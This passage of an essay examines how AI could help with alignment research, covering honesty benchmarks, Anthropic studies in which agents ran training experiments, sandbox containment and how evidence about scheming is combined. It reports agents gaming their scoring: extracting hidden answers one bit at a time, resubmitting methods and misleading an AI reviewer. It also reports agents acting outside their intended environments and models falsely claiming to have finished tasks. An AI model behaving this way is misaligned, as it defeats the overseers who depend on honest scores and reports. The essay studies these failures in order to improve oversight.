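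King expects this to stop an AI from cheating. The AI can't tamper with a reward, because there isn't one, and interfering with the real researcher would not change a definition that already exists. The AI could always propose to do nothing, and King argues that a plan that killed everyone would score worse, so a capable AI would not choose it.

King now thinks a serious flaw defeats the plan. Many arrangements of particles fit the description, and King weighs them using Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Christiano has argued that some quite short programs describe whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who may want to influence anyone using the method. They could produce predictions that match the data perfectly until a false one would benefit them. King's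 crude example is a simulated researcher with hostile nanobots in her bloodstream. Someone who replied to the post was more hopeful, arguing that there are several such methods and that the danger depends on which one people use and how.

King also lists more ordinary weaknesses. The proposal depends entirely on one researcher's psychology, so he suggests selecting and training her like an astronaut. The AI has to be good at a problem on which it will never receive feedback. And someone must already know how to make an AI pursue an arbitrary mathematical goal, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

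The method needs human input only when the team measures the researcher. After that, the definition is a fixed mathematical object. But to use it, an AI has to predict what a human would think over a very long time, which requires a better model of humans than almost any ordinary task does. An AI that had learned only mathematics would have to derive the researcher's psychology from the positions of her atoms. The method is therefore poorly suited to an AI with limited knowledge, even though everything the AI receives is mathematics.

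Hubinger's remedy might work through whole-brain emulation, because one could run an emulation of the researcher instead of predicting the researcher. Garrabrant suggested something similar as a deliberately silly proof of concept, in which a STEM AI would help turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent brain scanning, and simulated people would then do the thinking. People would still supply every human concept, with the confined AI contributing engineering.

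### Honesty as an example

Honesty seems easy to define as saying what one believes. Suppose a model believes that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. The model is honest if it says 1931 and dishonest if it says 1932 to please the user, even though 1932 is correct. A mathematician could write this definition as "statement equals belief", and a prover could immediately derive consequences from it.

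But a neural network consists of weights and activity, and neither comes labelled with beliefs. ARC made this problem central to its research agenda in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI contains a predictor of what the vault's cameras will show after each possible action. A thief might put a screen in front of a camera and display a picture of the diamond. The predictor may represent the theft internally, because it needs information about the screen to predict the picture, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

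ARC wants to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer, but two different reporters would get all of those cases right. One translates what the predictor represents into plain language. The other works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They disagree only when the video would fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly, so adding more cases with known answers doesn't help.

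The diamond example provides a good argument for confinement. A reporter that knew nothing about people could hardly learn to imitate their conclusions, so it would have to find some other way to answer. But it would still need to know what people mean by "still in the vault". Most people would probably say the diamond is still there if the thief replaced its atoms one at a time with identical ones, but they would not say so if he replaced it with glass. The predictor may track all the atoms correctly without representing the difference people care about.

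ARC has since developed a plan that relies less on questions and answers. It hopes to monitor training, detect structure as it forms in the model, and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. Much of this is mathematics that a confined prover could help with. But, like the accuracy guarantees for small networks, the estimate depends on which inputs the model will receive, and a chatbot's inputs come from people.

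MASK, a benchmark that researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, defines a model's belief by its behaviour, without looking inside the network. Each test concerns a claim whose truth is known. The testers first put the model under pressure to say something false, for example by making it the publicist for a company with something to hide and asking an awkward question. In separate conversations, they ask about the same claim in several neutral ways. If the neutral answers agree, MASK takes them as the model's belief. If the answer under pressure contradicts that belief, MASK counts it as a lie.

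MASK scores accuracy separately from honesty by comparing the model's belief with the truth. In the published results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models often lied under pressure. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Separating honesty from accuracy remains useful, because a test that only checked for true answers would have given the larger models credit for honesty.

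Under this definition, a model that tells the same lie in every conversation, neutral or not, gets a perfect honesty score on MASK. This is the same problem as ARC's, since a reporter that always gives the answer people would conclude is also perfectly consistent. MASK is useful for detecting models that change their answers under pressure, but a schemer might give the same false answers with or without pressure.

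A confined AI could do very little of this work. It could compare the answers once someone had reduced each one to "true", "false" or a number, but that step is trivial. The earlier steps all use knowledge of how people talk. People had to collect claims, invent believable reasons for lying, and decide what would count as a neutral question. A judge (another language model, in MASK's case) then had to work out what each free-form answer asserted.

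Some answers are hard to classify even for people. If the publicist avoids the question, MASK doesn't count this as a lie, but a customer who lost money because of the silence might disagree. A publicist could also say only true things and leave a false impression, or call a disastrous festival "unforgettable". A model that gives a claim a 60 per cent chance of being true but answers with a plain "yes" has overstated its confidence, and it isn't clear how much overstatement makes an answer dishonest. It is also unclear whether a model told to act as a publicist is lying or playing a part. An actor who says on stage that he is the king of Denmark deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is a play, but the publicist's customers may not know that anyone is acting.

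## Running training experiments

Even with a perfect definition of honesty, researchers would usually have to train models and measure the results to learn which training method makes a model more honest. An AI restricted to writing proofs can't do this. But a training experiment takes place almost entirely inside a computer, so an AI that runs one may still need very little access to the outside world.

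### What an experiment needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether training a chatbot on examples of polite disagreement makes it less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The team needs the chatbot's weights, code that adjusts them, and enough computing power to run it. The examples have to come from people or from a model that learned from people. The team also needs a measure of success, such as how often the chatbot drops a correct answer when a user objects.

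Once all of this is on one machine, training is arithmetic. In the smallest possible version, a model has a single weight, w, and should learn to output 2. Its error is (w − 2)², and each training step moves w in the direction that reduces the error. With a suitable step size, every step halves the distance to 2, so w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. A prover could skip the run and show that after n steps

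w = 2 − 2/2ⁿ

The arithmetic is the same whether the 2 is an arbitrary number or a rating that somebody gave.

Nobody has a formula that predicts the outcome of training a network with billions of weights. The code, the data and the random numbers determine that outcome, apart from rounding differences between machines, but the only practical way to learn it is to run the training. An AI could do this inside a sealed machine, without access to the outside world, if somebody had already put the weights, the data and a scoring program there.

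This would let the AI run code but not use a network, though it would not limit what the AI could know. Even a system that had learned only mathematics could learn about other subjects by questioning the chatbot it was training.

### From a sealed machine to the public

Experiments on small models are the easiest to confine. Anyone can download a model with a few billion weights, copy it to an isolated computer and train it there in an hour or two, and only the result has to leave the machine.

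Frontier-scale training is the same kind of computation, but it is harder to isolate because it needs a huge number of processors and a lot of supporting software, such as tools that record progress and control who can log in. The model may also be good at finding weaknesses in that software. Researchers can't always avoid these runs, because some problems don't appear in small models and some remedies stop working in large ones.

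Studies with human subjects can't take place in a sealed machine. The error rate in the off-switch game, for example, has to come from real people. A language model could stand in for them, but researchers would then need evidence that it makes the same mistakes.

Observing deployed systems requires the most contact with the world. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build better tests. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one case the model found many stuck processes and issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out.

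### Weak teachers and strong students

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme show how much of the work on small models AI agents can already do. In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong generalisation. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measuring how close it comes to the performance it would reach if trained on correct labels.

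The weak teacher in this study had about half a billion weights and the strong student about four billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's own score, and the strong ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has gained 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

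Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents thought of methods, wrote the code, ran the training and shared their findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of their methods treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 60 per cent of the time on examples like this one. The strong model, before any training, thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that reply B is better. Bayes' rule combines the two opinions:

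odds for B = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.7

Reply B therefore has about a 73 per cent chance of being better, and the student learns to favour it despite the teacher's label. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from the data, trains the student, and then repeats the calculation using the student's improved judgement. It had a PGR of 0.78. Apart from the wording of a few prompts, an agent could invent this method by knowing statistics and machine learning and very little about people. Human preferences enter the method through the weights and the labels.

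The agents' methods transferred better to mathematics than to code. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 when Wen and colleagues applied it to checking mathematical answers. The same method scored 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code.

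Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective" method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the unreliable-witness method, which scored 0.78, while the best method scored 0.97. They explain that the larger model's preferences on the new data were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the strong model had given reply B only a 51 per cent chance, the odds for B would have been about 0.7, and the teacher's label would have stood. They suspect they asked the model for its opinion too crudely, so a better version might still work.

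The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which is normally sensible but here bypassed the problem under study.

Agents could even extract hidden answers from the scoring program. An agent changed a single prediction and checked whether its score went up. A user can extract a long answer from a one-bit mathematical oracle in much the same way. Sealing the machine does not prevent this if the agent inside still receives its score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

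Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. But the agents could submit honest methods as often as they liked and use the test scores to improve them, so 0.97 is probably too high. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because in those tests Wen and colleagues allowed only the methods' settings to change.

People still guided the search by giving each agent a different but vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data or using tools for examining a model's internals. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In *Import AI 454* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls proposing research directions the only meaningful human role. That seems too strong, because people also chose the problem, built the measure of success,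 removed shortcuts from the data and caught the cheating.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten common failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

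A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks; the deception benchmarks came from MASK. Each score was calculated like PGR, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues combined the scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so agents had to improve the model's score on every benchmark. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

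By this measure, the best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy and 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), with the other failures in between. All ten failures also became less common on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

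The improvements had side effects. The models became worse at following precise instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the best method against reward hacking also lowered scores on school mathematics by ten points. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but at these sample sizes a drop generally had to exceed about 11 to 13 points for this check to catch it. They say the check therefore rules out a collapse in general abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

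Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to outperform it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

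Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents could test an idea, see the result and improve it. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky ones. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by five points, the top-scoring method would look about 13 points better than it was.

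The scoring was also harsh on untested ideas. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Someone able to run a single trial might have noticed that one benchmark had not improved and fixed the problem. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many methods, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

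In a fairer test of the value of human ideas, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Starting directions helped a lot in the weak-to-strong study, but those directions were vague and mainly kept the agents from all doing the same thing, while the human ideas in Chen's test were specific proposals. The agents in both of Chen's groups had also read the same published research, so they had human ideas to draw on either way.

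An example method against sycophancy shows what an agent has to know. The target model answers a question, and a template adds an objection such as "Are you sure?" The model then writes one reply that keeps to its answer and another that gives in. Training reduces the following loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(keep) / p₀(keep)) − log(p(give in) / p₀(give in))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts towards the reply that keeps to the answer.

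A mathematics-only AI could easily study this formula, but deciding to train on objections requires some idea of how people put pressure on a chatbot. The target model can supply much of the human material, and 74 per cent of the agents' methods drew on that model's output, but the agent still has to know what to ask for. In follow-up work on one run, Chen and colleagues restricted either the formula or the data and concluded that the formula mattered more. If that holds generally, a system with little knowledge of people could contribute usefully once somebody else had designed the examples.

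Cheating was less common than in the weak-to-strong study, or at least the monitors caught less of it. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. None of the cheating attempts became the reported method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was used both as the agent that cheated and as the judge that confirmed the cheating, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

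They also had a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, which covers only the ten failures, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the alignment training.

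### What the agents could reach

Both studies limited the agents' tools and information, but not what the agents already knew, since Claude is a general model. The following table shows the limits in the main experiments.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models to train | Two small open models | One open model of about 2 to 7 billion weights for each failure |
| Computing | A separate sandbox for each agent, with tools for training and running models | One H200 graphics processor for about 30 minutes per method |
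| Information | Code for existing methods | Web search, a shared survey of published methods, public datasets |
| Other agents | A shared forum and a store of code | A shared forum with code, and a leaderboard |
| Scores | Unlimited submissions to a remote scoring program | A separate scoring program, once a monitor had approved the code |
| Out of reach | Correct labels for the training and test data | Benchmark test examples, the hidden benchmark, and training data from larger models |

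Wen and colleagues don't say whether their agents could search the web. Chen and colleagues tested how much web access mattered by removing parts of their setup in runs on sycophancy. The agents did not do detectably worse without the internet. Without the survey of published methods, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, and without the forum it fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent.

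Each condition was a single run, so these differences could be partly luck. But it makes sense that agents would need published knowledge more than a live connection. Somebody could copy the papers into the sealed machine in advance. The agents' tools would stay confined, but the papers would give them a lot of information about people and about how researchers test AI.

### Keeping the machine sealed

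Running experiments on a sealed machine helps only if the AI system cannot act outside it. In 2026, research and test agents from several companies acted outside the environments their developers intended, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) and later reports describe.

After one such incident in September, OpenAI paused training and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it now trains them without internet access, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will continue until the company considers its safeguards adequate.

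OpenAI's decision suggests that even frontier training can go on without the internet, although models meant to work online may learn less this way. Making sure that the connection is really closed is harder. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reduced its training systems' outside connections but kept some for measurements, logging and checking identities. When it later used AI agents to look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every one of these services. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

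### When the best test is unsafe

Some alignment experiments would be dangerous even if researchers had all the computing power and data they wanted. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. For example, the most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, but a harmful drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict its effects on people.

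Research on making AI more capable has some tests that are fairly direct and fairly safe. A company that wants more profitable AI can release a product and see whether it makes money. If the product fails, the company loses money and may face lawsuits, but it can learn from the failure and try again. It may be hard to say whether a research idea is good, but researchers can eventually see whether it improves benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that collecting this kind of feedback is safe, not that making AI more capable is.

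The most direct test of a plan for controlling superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence and see whether a catastrophe followed, but nobody could learn from a failed test. A safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human judges, but this may produce research that only looks good. Griffin thinks automated alignment research can keep up with capabilities research only if somebody finds tests that are both reasonably direct and reasonably safe.

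Weak-to-strong experiments attempt such a test. They are safe because the student is small, and researchers can measure its mistakes because they already have the correct labels. But the test is less direct, since the student has no hidden goal and isn't trying to fool its teacher.

Even if an isolated computer could contain a superintelligence during a dangerous test, the system might behave well only because it was contained. In that case, the first real test of its behavior would come when it was released.

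Chen and colleagues expect a milder version of the problem much sooner. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see a rare failure. Alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, even if none of the tests was dangerous.

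### Fixing problems as they appear

If the most direct test is unsafe, researchers might still make progress through theory or experiments on weaker systems. Nicholas Decker, who writes an economics blog, is sceptical about working ahead in this way. He wrote *AI Alignment is the Default* in response to AI 2040, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use AI to research alignment, and only then continue. He thinks alignment research consists of patching particular bugs and that nobody will find anything deep without contact with the systems.

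Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When they discover that metal fatigue can destroy an engine, for instance, they introduce inspections and move on to the next problem. They also test proactively and build in redundancy, but they don't work on preventing flying saucers from crashing. He adds that people who wrote about AI on LessWrong in the 2000s foresaw that AI might do things we don't want, but they imagined a program that somebody had written and apparently didn't anticipate machine learning.

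A reader replied below the essay that AI 2040 would pause development only once quite capable systems existed, which researchers would then study. This answers Decker's objection to the plan well, but it still applies to a mathematics-only AI working on systems that nobody has built.

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied to Decker with a thought experiment. Decker falls into Hell, where slow and rather stupid demons enslave him. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and after a while he stops doing either. The demons now plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. They aren't worried about a revolt, because beatings have solved every problem so far and they plan to deal with new ones as they arise. But Decker obeys them only because they are stronger than he is.

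Alexander thinks AI systems fall somewhere between aeroplanes and people. Aeroplanes don't cooperate to mislead the engineers who test them, but AI agents in a July 2026 test tried to deceive the system that scored them. He also argues that punishing a behaviour does not determine what the learner takes from it. A child punished for stealing biscuits may conclude that stealing is wrong, or may just become more careful about getting caught. He concedes that cheating learned in one kind of training may not spread to other situations, which makes the July incident slightly weaker evidence.

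Alexander is right that trial and error can fail once a system is strong enough to prevent its overseers from correcting it. The aviation comparison does not cover this case, because an aeroplane cannot try to hide its faults. Yet Alexander's main evidence came from watching a new system do something its developers had not planned for, which supports Decker's claim that researchers learn from contact with real systems. Both could be right, since researchers may have to study each new generation of AI and learn enough from it before the next one is too powerful to correct.

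Much then depends on whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones, and Anthropic's two studies give mixed evidence. The methods against the ten failures still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the weak-to-strong method brought no measurable improvement on Sonnet 4. None of these models could have overpowered the people training it. A mathematics-only AI might help develop a theory of when such lessons carry over, but researchers would have to train many models of different sizes to test it.

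## Judging results and combining them

Even if every experiment replicates and every proof passes its checker, somebody still has to decide whether the results mean that the next AI system is safe to use. If a model scores 98 per cent on an honesty test at five laboratories, it may be honest. It may also have recognised that it was being tested, or the test may have put it under less pressure than real users will. Running the same test at a sixth laboratory won't show which explanation is right.

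Proofs need interpreting too, since a valid proof may rest on a false assumption or prove the wrong statement.

### Measuring alignment by proxy

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go wrong when results are judged and combined, even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents does research to show that the next generation is not scheming. Developers combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment. If the estimated risk is low, they deploy the new agents and have them do research on their own successors. A convincing but wrong assessment is worse than a failure to align the successors that developers know about, because a misaligned system may then do the next round of research.

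The most direct tests of a powerful AI are too dangerous, so researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much each proxy shows. Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgment hard to supervise, which means people may approve a wrong conclusion.

They support this with the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovers from such mistakes because physicists can test their ideas. Psychology recovers less well because its claims are harder to test. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after deploying a misaligned AI.

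Physicists' belief in the ether shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but it doesn't show how often experts are wrong about alignment. Alignment researchers can also discover some mistakes with little effort, for instance when a method fails on a small model. The argument is more worrying for questions that experiments on small models can't answer, such as whether a far more capable system would behave differently once nobody could stop it.

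### Ten clean studies

People may interpret every study correctly and still combine the results badly. Suppose that ten studies test a new model for scheming and none detects any. Each study misses scheming half the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. Before the studies, the model is as likely to be scheming as not.

If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that the model is scheming is then

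(1/1024) / (1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being false. If it is true, the studies work as before. If it is false, they always come out clean. A scheming model now passes all ten with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/1024), or about 0.201, so the probability of scheming is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%

Anyone who treated these studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, even if they made no mistake about any individual study.

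More studies of the same kind barely help. The probability of scheming is about 18 per cent after five clean studies, 17 per cent after ten, and still 17 per cent after a thousand. Adding one clean study that didn't depend on the assumption would reduce it to about 9 per cent. Checking the assumption would help even more. If researchers cut the chance that it is false from 20 to 2 per cent, the original ten studies would leave about a 2 per cent chance of scheming.

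The ten clean results should also raise researchers' probability that the assumption is false from 20 to 33 per cent, because broken tests always come out clean, while working tests would probably have caught a schemer.

These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is realistic. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the "persona selection model", the theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model has learned from text. Studies can also share a method, a reviewer's bias or the AI that carried them out. Some dependencies don't appear when researchers compare studies two at a time. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: the first result, the second result and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

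The dependencies can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might rely on the assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all become unreliable at once if a new model learned to do so.

A prover could do all the arithmetic in this example, but it couldn't supply the 20 per cent or notice an assumption that none of the studies mentions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety engineers have proposed drawing dependencies as a network of probabilities. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) considers Bayesian methods alongside two alternatives but leaves open which of them should combine confidence across different kinds of evidence. Any such method can include only the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

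### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Human research has all these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder for people to catch. One reason is that developers train AI on human approval, which removes only the errors people notice.

Suppose that a body of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. Training then eliminates 45 of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find about 10 errors instead of 50, so the research looks much better to them, but they still miss about 45. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training optimises AI research for approval more strongly.

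AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers would probably spot that file name if they thought to look. But models can sometimes identify a text's author from very subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from something that no reviewer would check.

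AI can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and some of its arguments may use concepts that people can't understand. If agents start choosing their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that tries to improve scores on it.

Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often models share mistakes on simpler tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially similar errors among models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and two other models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If all forecasters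 make errors of the same typical size, averaging three forecasts reduces the error by only about 8 per cent when the correlation is 0.77, compared with about 32 per cent when it is 0.2.

Asking several models to check an answer may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. These figures make it unsafe to assume that models' errors are independent, but they don't show how strongly errors in alignment research are correlated, because legal questions and forecasts are quite unlike research papers and GPT-4o is an old model.

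There is less evidence that people will miss the errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These are serious faults, but people found them. There are plausible reasons to expect reviewers to miss more in future, but this is still a prediction.

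### Two unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI researchers avoid difficult judgements by giving agents a score to improve, as Anthropic's two studies did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead asked human experts to judge the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

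One of the two questions bears on alignment, namely whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other is how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data has become much less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and full access to the web.

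The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults on rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments. During the runs, people fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few warning signals, which failed, and concluded that no signal from inside the model could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

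The agents got plenty of criticism from an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They needed to decide which objections mattered and when to start again. Neither paper deserved acceptance, so Kirgis and colleagues warn that the reviewer may simply reject everything, which would make it a poor judge for training better agents.

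Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. Agents that could answer three in four such questions would still fail both about 6 per cent of the time. The logs are better evidence of how agents fail, especially because GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions with different software. However, it improved on the first attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it.

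The grading was not blind, so the authors may have preferred their own approach or marked down work they knew an AI had produced. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They have published the reviews so others can judge for themselves, and they plan to test newer models. Alignment work can also be useful without meeting the standard of a top conference.

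The expert reviewers easily found the flaws in these papers, so the papers don't confirm the fear that AI research will look convincing when it is wrong. The agents were also fairly honest, and dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. But the reviewers were unusually well prepared because they had already spent months on the same questions, and few alignment results will have reviewers like that. Kirgis and colleagues also say that grading in this depth takes days per paper.

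### Breaking a judgement into parts

Developers could start by improving human judgement, either by training reviewers, by requiring agents to point out their most important decisions, or by using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Bowkis and colleagues think this would help but probably not be enough, so they turn to scalable oversight.

Decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones. To judge whether the next model is scheming, a reviewer can ask narrower questions, such as whether a particular experiment worked and whether its result applies to larger models. AI systems can help answer these questions and break them down further. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and attack the weakest step in each other's argument, until a person has only a single step to judge.

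Some evidence suggests that debate helps people judge answers correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges heard either a debate or a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and human advisers often misled them by obscuring the relevant evidence. Some debate procedures also come with mathematical guarantees that a program can catch a false claim with only a few human judgements, but the guarantees depend on those judgements being correct.

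Some parts of an alignment question may be almost as hard as the whole. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Experts could easily disagree about this. Carlsmith has a similar worry about a huge team of casual online workers assessing a new string theory paper. Splitting the paper into small tasks probably wouldn't make up for what the workers don't know.

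Correct answers can also be combined wrongly. In the example of the ten studies, a reviewer could ask about each study, get ten correct answers, and still multiply them to reach a wrong risk estimate of 0.1 per cent. Debate works best when a claim follows deductively from a series of steps, because one false step then defeats the argument, but here none of the individual answers is false. A debater could point out the assumption the studies share if it knew about it, but the judge would still have to decide whether that assumption has a 2 or a 20 per cent chance of being false.

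These methods also remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production, though laboratories don't publish everything they do.

### Training on easier tasks

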